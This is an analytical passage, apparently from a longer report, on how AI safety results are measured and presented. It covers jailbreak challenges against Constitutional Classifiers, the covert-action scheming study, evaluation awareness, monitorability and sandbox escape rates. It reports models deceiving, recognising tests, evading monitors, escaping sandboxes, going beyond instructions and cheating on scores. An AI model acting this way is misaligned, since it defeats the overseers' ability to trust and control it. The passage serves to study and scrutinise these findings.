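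Similar errors can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In May 2024, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) described a bug in the evaluation code of a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Changing one line of code reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

Corrections to attack papers spread as unevenly as other corrections. A copy of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* on ar5iv, a site that converts preprints into web pages, is the first version, which contains the 4% and 1% figures.

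## February 2025 to February 2026: Constitutional Classifiers and the public challenge

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a jailbreak defence called Constitutional Classifiers and invited the public to spend a week trying to break it. Circuit breakers had gone more than a month before a serious outside attack, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble more than three months. Hundreds of people attacked Constitutional Classifiers in the first week, and Anthropic published the outcome on the same page as the original claim.

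### How the classifiers work

The defence leaves Claude unchanged and adds two classifiers, which are language models trained to judge text. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks Claude's reply as it is generated and can stop it partway through. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both on text generated from a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's blog post announcing the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

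To make the training data, the team has a model without safety training write questions for every category on the list, along with harmless and harmful answers. The team then translates and paraphrases these, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds harmless questions from contractors. If a new danger appears, the team can edit the list and generate new data.

The output classifier has to decide before it has seen the whole reply. After each token t it gives a probability pₜ that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if pₜ passes a threshold. Training minimises

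λ · (next-token loss) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ),

where y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as pₜ moves away from y. The first term, weighted by a constant λ, is the usual loss for predicting text and keeps the training stable. Early in training, pₜ is the classifier's score at that token. Later it becomes the highest score so far, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. If a harmless recipe scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 at three successive tokens, the second and third both count as 0.7, so the classifier pays for the false alarm even though it changed its mind.

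Lowering the classifier's threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, so readers need the refusal rate of the same system at the same threshold to interpret a robustness figure.

### Two systems in one announcement

The announcement reported two tests, and they were tests of different systems.

| | Prototype | Updated system |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
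| Test | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic on Claude.ai | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computing cost | High | 23.7% |

Anthropic tested the prototype through HackerOne with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people to try to make the prototype answer ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 per report. Participants knew the system's architecture, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Because motivated people could adapt their attacks, this was a far better test than a fixed list of attacks. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half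 the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

The figure of 3,000 hours was a cautious one. The team's best estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417, and the announcement used the bottom of the range. (The estimate leans on participants' own reports of their hours, which could be too high.)

But the prototype refused 44% of all traffic, which made it nearly useless as a product, and some of its robustness must have come from blocking almost anything near the subject. The blog post says that the prototype refused too many harmless queries, but readers had to open the paper to find the figure.

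The updated system was practical, but the evidence for its robustness was weaker. The prompts included 5,681 attempts built with techniques absent from the training data, some designed to get past classifiers, so the test was harder than repeating old attacks. A jailbreak also counted as successful if the answer covered just a quarter of the topics in an unsafeguarded model's answer. But nobody adjusted the attacks in response to what the classifiers blocked, so the evaluation was mostly static. The team had also discarded prompts that failed on a model without safety training, so the 86% doesn't measure how often a typical jailbreak works on Claude.

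Anthropic wrote that the updated system had "a similar level of robustness" to the prototype. The two tests couldn't establish that, since they used different attacks on different subjects. The paper makes a closer comparison by combining the updated method with the prototype's broader list of forbidden content. These classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic and did better than the prototype on a sample of the bounty's prompts, though Sharma and colleagues warn that participants had aimed those prompts at the prototype. A reader who wanted to know how much traffic the classifiers would refuse if they covered all four kinds of weapon needed the 1.74% figure, not 0.38%.

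Some shorter accounts treated the two tests as tests of the same system. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* gives the automated results first and then presents the bounty as a further test of the same classifiers. Its readers would reasonably have concluded that one system had withstood 3,000 hours of attack and raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* called the fall from 86% to 4.4% an 81.6% reduction, but it was a fall of 81.6 percentage points, or 95% in relative terms. The Decoder (2025) was also brief but distinguished the two versions, giving the prototype's drawbacks in one sentence before turning to the improved version.

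### What counts as universal

On launch day, Simon Willison (2025) objected to the bounty's goal in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a post on his software blog. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap.

The bounty results give him some support. Nine reports got answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. The paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of queries in a domain, but its headline result counted only jailbreaks that worked on all ten questions. However, many of the best-scoring reports had exploited the grading, for instance with long answers that earned points without being very useful. When the team required as much detail as an unsafeguarded model gives, no report got answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six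 across all their reports.

Sharma and colleagues care about universality because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which matches the best participant's record, the chance of getting detailed answers to ten steps in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The paper offers a model of this kind as an illustration, and it assumes that steps are independent and equally hard. The bounty questions weren't equally hard, since participants got past the safeguards on the easiest one in over 30 reports and on the hardest in four. An attacker who is missing one step may also find it elsewhere.

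The criterion is defensible for this threat model, but it is a poor measure of whether harmful information gets out. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic was still relying on the criterion in June 2026, when it classed a disputed jailbreak of a newer model as narrow and non-universal.

### The challenge, 3 to 10 February

The public demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. On the first day, users found a bug in the interface that let them move up a level without jailbreaking the model. One of them was Pliny the Liberator, a prolific jailbreaker with a large following on X. While the bug remained, users' posts about reaching a high level were not evidence about the classifiers.

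The bounty had a similar problem. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found that an implementation error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply. Anthropic attributed this to the deployment and did not count it against the classifiers. That is a fair way to measure a classifier, but a user of a real product with the same error would still have received those tokens.

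The challenge had no prize at first, but on 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, posted on X on 9 February that after roughly 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours, someone had passed all eight levels. He added that "a universal jailbreak has yet to be found". The demo closed the next day, and Anthropic published the results on 13 February. The challenge had drawn 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four participants or teams had passed every level, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal, one borderline and two not universal. It paid all four a total of $55,000, which HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to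 the Test* confirms.

Leike's post holds up well. He led with the bad news for his employer, said how much effort the break had taken, and wrote that no one had found a universal jailbreak "yet". That last part was out of date within four days. The Decoder put the post at the top of its launch article and it remained the latest news there about the challenge, so later readers would have learned that no universal jailbreak existed. The Decoder also wrote that someone had bypassed all the security mechanisms, a slightly stronger claim than Leike's.

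Anthropic added the results to its original post, with a dated change log, so anyone who follows an old link to the claim also finds the successful attack below it. Readers of a preprint about a defence that was later broken usually don't get such an update. Anthropic also disclosed faults in the automated grader, a version of Claude that decided whether an answer was detailed enough. The grader had refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for question 4. Anthropic calculated that a better grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions, and it re-marked the work of two people who had stopped at the last level.

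The original post had said that the classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak, only make them much harder to find. One success in a week is consistent with that. But a reader could easily have inferred from "no universal jailbreak" and "3,000 hours" that the classifiers stopped all universal jailbreaks, and the success showed that they didn't.

### What thousands of hours can show

People found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of testing the prototype, and one in about 3,700 hours of testing the demo. This difference is only weak evidence that the demo was less robust. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate r per hour of effort. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−rT). If the prototype had the demo's rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would still be a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours.

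The same formula gives a rough upper limit on r for any test with no successes. If rT is 3, the chance of finding nothing is about 5%, so T hours without a success make rates above 3/T unlikely. After 3,000 such hours, the rate could still be as high as one universal jailbreak per thousand hours.

Totals like these also include the hours of everyone who failed. The demo's participants averaged about 11 hours each, and most probably never came close. Anthropic's paid testers later found four universal jailbreaks in classifiers of the same design and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. An attacker with the right skills may need a few days, even if participants together need thousands of hours.

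### The 2026 successor

Anthropic kept paying people to attack the classifiers. On 22 May 2025, it announced a new bounty in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), just after an invitation-only one had ended. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the results of testing and how they rebuilt the system in response.

The original classifiers judged prompts and replies separately, and some replies look harmless to a reader who hasn't seen the question. The new exchange classifier reads the two together. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so the team added a cheap first stage that screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. In the final version the first stage is a linear probe on Claude's internal activations. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score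 for those exchanges is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Fabien Roger had argued for probes in 2024 as the simple alternative to circuit breakers, and here they did well. On about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts, the probe came close to a separate classifier that costs far more to run, and the pair beat either one alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. The combined image detectors that He and colleagues broke in 2017 had lacked this advantage. (The saved attempts were a static test, so an attacker who targets both at once could find more overlap.)

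The table gives the results of the human testing. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unsafeguarded model's answers. A universal vulnerability gets answers with that level of detail to all eight.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Refusals on real traffic |
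|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | None in the bounty | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | None | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and hard to dispute, while the gain in robustness is likely but less certain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, but a system as easy to break as the February 2025 demo would have had a 63% chance of the same result.

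A footnote to the paper contains a more direct reason for caution. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version either, but expert testers working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the public post about the successor, presents the results more favorably than the paper in two places. It mentions the one universal jailbreak found against the first generation during the challenge but omits the four found in later testing. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic had said it was not statistically significant. In the paper's comparison of the two generations, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

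In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, announced in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack took months of research to develop, and Anthropic agreed that it would have met the bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

### How much effort safeguards now take to break

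The UK AI Security Institute has also measured how much effort experts need to jailbreak several companies' models, which gives some idea of whether Anthropic's experience is typical. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have examined, but the time this takes has changed. The report compares two systems, released six months apart, in tests on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes, using a vulnerability that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak.

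That is a factor of about 40, based on two systems. The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes it as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which sounds like an industry-wide trend. The institute's own account describes much less uniform progress, with some recent systems still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an institute researcher said that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

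More capable models were not reliably harder to break either. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its robustness. The institute attributes the gains to the effort companies put into particular safeguards. Someone who reads that jailbreaks have become 40 times harder therefore needs to know which model and which kind of request the figure describes, because it can differ by a factor of 30 for the same product.

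### Announcing and testing at once

An open challenge can show how much effort people have put into breaking a defence. Without that information, readers usually can't tell whether a new defence that survives a month is strong or whether nobody has tried to break it. Anthropic counted the chats and estimated the hours participants spent, so even a week without a successful attack would have been informative. It also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so the result applies to one fixed system.

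The challenge was in some ways easier for attackers than a real attack would be. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to follow harmful instructions would have to find out by experiment. Anthropic also did not use the monitoring and quick repairs it could use against real attackers. Other conditions favoured the defence. Attackers had seven days and one subject, and the top prize of $20,000 may have been too small to attract the most capable people or persuade them to hand over a method they could use again.

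As in Gray Swan's contest, nobody scored the system's helpfulness, so the 44% prototype would have been a formidable entrant.

The remaining problem is that Anthropic wrote the questions, ran the grader and decided which of the four winning jailbreaks were universal. It ruled against itself in one case and paid people it didn't have to pay, so there is no sign that it abused this position. But whether there were one or two universal jailbreaks depended on how it judged a borderline entry. Pliny, who had run into the interface bug on the first day, later called for the challenge data to be made public, according to a podcast summary in Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*. Publishing all of it would give working jailbreaks to anyone who wanted them. Anthropic could have shown the four winning entries to an outside judge with little of that risk, and the judge could have settled the borderline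 case.

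## From September 2025: headline multipliers in safety announcements

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had reduced the model's tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content by 82% compared with its previous model, GPT-3.5, but it did not give either model's rate in that sentence. An 82% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 9%, which leaves a model that answers about one disallowed request in eleven, or a fall from 1% to 0.18%, which leaves one that answers fewer than one in 500. For toxic language, OpenAI did give both rates on a standard test, 6.48% for GPT-3.5 and 0.73% for GPT-4, so readers could see how much had changed and how much was left.

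A headline multiplier is a single ratio that people use to summarise a whole result, such as "an 82% reduction" or the equivalent "5.6 times fewer". By 2025 AI companies were using headline multipliers for claims about deception, which is much harder to test than refusal.

### The covert-action study

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, announced that they had reduced covert actions in two models about thirtyfold. The announcement, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025), uses "scheming" to mean pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims. Nobody can count secret aims directly, so the two teams counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. A model that falsely reports finishing a job has taken a covert action, even if its only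 aim was to appear to have finished.

The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about a short list of written principles before it acts. One principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Another requires the model to refuse and alert a human if it can't comply with the rest. The teams trained the models against a single type of covert behaviour, then tested them on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these evaluations separately for other situations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

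Those ratios are 32.5 and 29, so OpenAI's "about a 30× improvement" is accurate. (Because 0.4% is rounded, the ratio for o3 could be anywhere from 29 to 37.) The tests also differed from the training, so they are better evidence than a score on familiar problems.

OpenAI put the main limits next to the ratio, writing that "rare but serious failures remained" and that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results. In some of the failures, a model reasoned that it wasn't supposed to lie and then lied. The teams also trained a version of o4-mini to covertly sabotage GPT-5, then checked whether the new training would suppress that goal. It mostly did, but the teams searched further and found cases where the model still pursued it. This was a fairly easy test, because they had not designed the model to resist retraining.

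The post is less precise about its main term. Its summary gives 13% and 0.4% as rates of covert actions, but further down it uses the same numbers to describe o3's "scheming propensity". Press coverage was also split between the two terms. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reported a thirtyfold reduction in covert actions and kept both caveats. eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* reported the same rates as "occurrences of scheming", so a reader would conclude that OpenAI had measured hidden agendas.

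One of the researchers interpreted the numbers much more pessimistically when answering questions on a forum. The researcher described willingness to take covert actions as a very easy part of the scheming problem, and said the study shows that current techniques don't solve even that.

### What a thirtyfold fall is worth

In percentage points, o3's rate fell by 12.6. How much safer that makes anyone depends on how many opportunities the model has to misbehave. If p is the chance of a covert action at each opportunity, and the opportunities are independent, the chance of at least one in n opportunities is

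1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Opportunities | At least one covert action, at 13% | At least one, at 0.4% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.4% | 32.5 |
| 10 | 75% | 3.9% | 19 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 33% | 3 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 1.02 |

If every covert action causes an hour of extra work, the training saves 97% of those hours, and the thirtyfold figure is the one a manager needs. If a single successful deception could do lasting damage, the lower rows matter more, because the training mostly delays the first covert action. At a rate of 13%, the chance of at least one covert action passes one half at about the fifth opportunity, and at 0.4% it does so at about the 173rd. A company that runs a model thousands of times a day would reach that point within hours.

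Real failures probably cluster, which also makes the average misleading. If all 26 evaluations counted equally, a model could average 0.4% by misbehaving 10.4% of the time in one of them and never in the other 25. A user whose work resembled that one evaluation might notice little improvement.

A result of zero failures needs the same care, because a model that passes n independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the limit on undiscovered jailbreaks per hour of testing Constitutional Classifiers came from the same reasoning. If a model used to fail 13% of the time and now passes 100 tests without a failure, its true rate could still be 3%, which would be only about a fourfold improvement. It would take about 750 tests without a failure to be confident that the rate was no higher than o3's 0.4%.

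Ratios still have advantages besides brevity. The two OpenAI models started from different rates and improved by similar ratios, 32.5 and 29, but by rather different numbers of percentage points, 12.6 and 8.4, so the ratio better describes what the training did. Absolute rates in such tests are also somewhat artificial, because researchers build the environments to elicit failures. If training reduces failures by the same factor everywhere, the ratio carries over to ordinary use, but the 13% starting rate does not. Ratios also allow quick comparisons between methods tested on the same attacks. For example, Anthropic reported a nearly twentyfold reduction, from 86% to 4.4%, for its classifiers.

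### How tests and graders change a ratio

OpenAI could check whether the factor is the same everywhere, because it also measured deception in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. The most common problem in those conversations is a false claim to have solved a task.

| Result | Before | After | Ratio | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 32.5 | 12.6 |
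| o4-mini, covert actions | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29 | 8.4 |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4 against GPT-3.5, toxic text | 6.48% | 0.73% | 8.9 | 5.75 |
| GPT-4 against GPT-3.5, disallowed requests | Not stated | Not stated | 5.6 | Unknown |

The realistic chats produced the smallest ratio in the table but the largest fall in points. OpenAI warned that this test used a different method and wasn't directly comparable with the others, and wrote that it did not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. But this test is the closest to what users do, and someone who remembered only "thirtyfold" would badly overestimate the reduction it found.

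The apparent size of a safety improvement can depend on the test, even when one company grades the same two models in one table. In its February 2025 report on GPT-4.5, OpenAI compared the model with the older GPT-4o. Unsafe answers fell from 2% to 1%, or by half, on the standard set of forbidden requests. They fell from 17% to 15%, or by about an eighth, on a more challenging set, and from 5.5% to 2%, or by nearly two-thirds, on prompts from WildChat. On another test, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 11% to 15%. OpenAI used none of these ratios and wrote that GPT-4.5 was "generally on par" with GPT-4o, which seems right.

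Small errors can also change a ratio a lot when its denominator is very small. The 2% and 1% in that comparison are rounded to whole percentages, so the true ratio could be anything from 1 to 5.

Grader errors can distort a ratio in either direction. Suppose the true rate of deception falls from 13% to 0.4%, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. The measured rates would be 13.9% and 1.4%, so a thirtyfold improvement would look like a tenfold one. If the grader instead flags no honest answers but misses the same share of deception before and after training, the ratio doesn't change. But if it catches 90% of cases before training and only 45% afterwards, because the remaining deception is subtler, the measured ratio doubles from 32.5 to 65. This error is especially worrying for research on scheming, since training a model not to deceive might instead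 teach it to deceive less visibly. OpenAI's post discusses this risk at length and warns that the two outcomes look the same from outside.

### Whether the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, may explain part of the gap between 32.5 and 2.2. Both models write out their reasoning before they act, and the teams edited that reasoning to test the effect of awareness. The models took more covert actions when the teams removed remarks such as "this might be an alignment test", and fewer when the teams inserted such remarks.

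The training had also made the remarks more common. Apollo found that o3 mentioned evaluation 2.3% of the time before training and 4.5% afterwards, while o4-mini's rate rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. Training for capability alone can have a larger effect. In an experimental OpenAI run with no safety training, such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6%.

These remarks alone can't explain much of the fall. If o3 behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test and otherwise misbehaved as often as before, a rise in mentions from 2.3% to 4.5% would lower its covert actions only from 13% to 12.7%. For awareness to explain the whole fall, o3 would have to recognise nearly every test and almost never write that down. That seems unlikely, but models can recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody knows how often these two did. OpenAI concluded only that awareness could explain some of the reduction.

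### "Most aligned"

Some announcements give a ranking instead of a ratio. Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 as its most aligned frontier model yet. Two months later it described Claude Opus 4.5 in similar terms and added that it suspected no other developer had a better-aligned model. In April 2026 it called Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

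The evidence for such rankings comes largely from automated audits, in which one model plays a user in an awkward scenario and another grades how the tested model behaves. A new model ranks first if its average score is better than its predecessors' scores. A company can therefore truthfully claim the top ranking for every release, even if each model is only slightly better than the last. The claim doesn't show how large the improvement was or how the model behaves in situations the audit left out.

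Anthropic's two statements about Mythos Preview are compatible, because risk depends not only on how often a model misbehaves but also on how many high-stakes tasks people give it. If a model misbehaves a tenth as often per task, but people give it a hundred times as many tasks in which misbehaviour would be serious, serious incidents become ten times as common. A reader who sees only "best-aligned" would guess that they become rarer.

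A good average can also hide a high rate of misbehaviour in one setting. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude Mythos 5, a later model, had gone beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity test and affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use. Unlike "most aligned", though, it has a stated denominator and a described setting.

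Denominators can mislead too. Anthropic first looked for cases of Claude breaking into real systems during tests by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed three. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, the scan had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case turned up in August. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Anyone who compared those two rates would find that the danger had shrunk more than 2,500-fold, when all that had changed was how many irrelevant transcripts somebody had searched. (Anthropic made no such comparison.)

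Researchers who think current models are well aligned may still think the larger problem is unsolved. In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), which he had first written for colleagues. He judges most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. A post that quoted only one of these views would misrepresent him.

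### Ten failures in small models

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had "found fixes" for ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. The technology site The New Stack made a stronger claim in a headline preserved in Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026). The title of the paper they were describing uses a more modest verb.

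In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each failure to a team of five Claude agents. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, got a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The models had about two to seven billion parameters and came from other developers, though a reader of the headline might suppose that Claude was repairing itself.

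The score is the share of the gap to perfection that a method closes,

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline),

combined across three to five benchmarks by a geometric mean, so that a method can't win by doing well on one and nothing on another. Anthropic's post gives a range from 26% to 96% across the ten failures. On a benchmark that counts acceptable answers, closing 96% of the gap leaves one twenty-fifth of the failures. Closing 26% leaves nearly three-quarters of them, and few people would call that fixed.

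Even these scores are somewhat inflated, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because each is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with a typical random error of three points, the winner would look about eight points better than it was. The improvement seems real, though. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures, and separate automated audits showed gains in nearly every condition. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

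In its post, Anthropic describes the methods as leaving capabilities undamaged, while Chen and colleagues describe them as "largely preserving" capabilities. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it caused a statistically clear drop on one of three tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. A method could still pass if it caused a small loss on these tests or a large loss in an ability they didn't cover.

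The post also shows how much a multiplier depends on the baseline. For deception, a chart shows that Claude closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, which makes Claude more than four times as good. But the human figure is the average of six people's proposals, and according to the same post, Claude did only 20% better than the best of them. The people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, so neither Anthropic nor the paper treats this as a direct contest.

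A second experiment produced a much bigger multiplier. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within 60 hours it found a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. Chen and colleagues write that this is two to three orders of magnitude less data than published training methods use. Their two comparisons used 300,000 and 1.4 million examples, which is 125 and about 580 times as many. In its post, Anthropic instead compares the result with its own production training and calls it "roughly 15,000 times more efficient".

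All three ratios may be correct. But production training must address far more than ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment-relevant training. The 2,400 examples also exclude the more than 50 solutions Claude tried along the way. The 15,000 figure therefore compares the amounts of training data used by two procedures with different tasks, and reading it as progress on alignment would be a mistake.

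The second half of The New Stack's headline said Claude "tried to cheat 2.4% of the time". That figure is correct (39 of 1,601 attempts), but 26 of the 39 involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Four Signals' summary says Claude stole test labels, which Anthropic had mentioned as something it learned earlier. Chen and colleagues excluded every flagged attempt from their reported results.

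An Anthropic experiment from earlier in 2026 had already given a reason to wait before applying results from small models to large ones. Nine copies of Claude worked on training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. On a scale where 1 means the strong model did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers, the copies scored 0.97 and two human researchers scored 0.23. Anthropic reported that the best method then scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on coding. The Decoder led its coverage with the later finding that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model.

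### METR's review of "low" risk

Some safety claims come as a single word. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the previous rating was "very low". Someone who saw only the new rating would have found it reassuring, even though the rated risk had increased.

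In March, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR (2026) disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, which it thought might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. The August report lists the same problem among its limitations.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public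 version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This affects what the rating implies about future models. Training that made one model safe may also work on a more capable successor, but if the model is safe because it can't do much harm, each gain in capability weakens the case for calling the risk low.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A summary of the review has to include both an agreement and a serious criticism, which is hard to do in a headline. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) does so in a ten-word heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

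### Reasoning that monitors cannot read

The covert-action study relied on researchers being able to read the models' reasoning, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that the field was unprepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning researchers cannot read. The UK AI Security Institute has since used its pre-release tests to track how well models can be monitored. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. The institute's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states, "Alignment is not solved".

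In 45% of its attempts to escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a model can reach), Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of attempts, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. That is a threefold increase, but the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. Whether that is still an increase depends on how often the earlier models refused. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

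The result most relevant to the 2025 study concerns unwritten reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out unprompted.

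If researchers repeated the covert-action study on such a model and again found a fall from 13% to 0.4%, the result would be weaker evidence than it was in 2025. It was unlikely then that the whole fall came from models silently recognizing nearly every test. That explanation becomes more plausible as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

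## October 2025: twelve published defences re-tested, and what prizes had signalled

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions reported that they had broken twelve published defences for language models, including circuit breakers. The developers of most of these defences had claimed that almost no attacks succeeded. The team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two of its members, Carlini and Tramèr, had also helped break defences for image classifiers between 2018 and 2020.

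### The twelve defences

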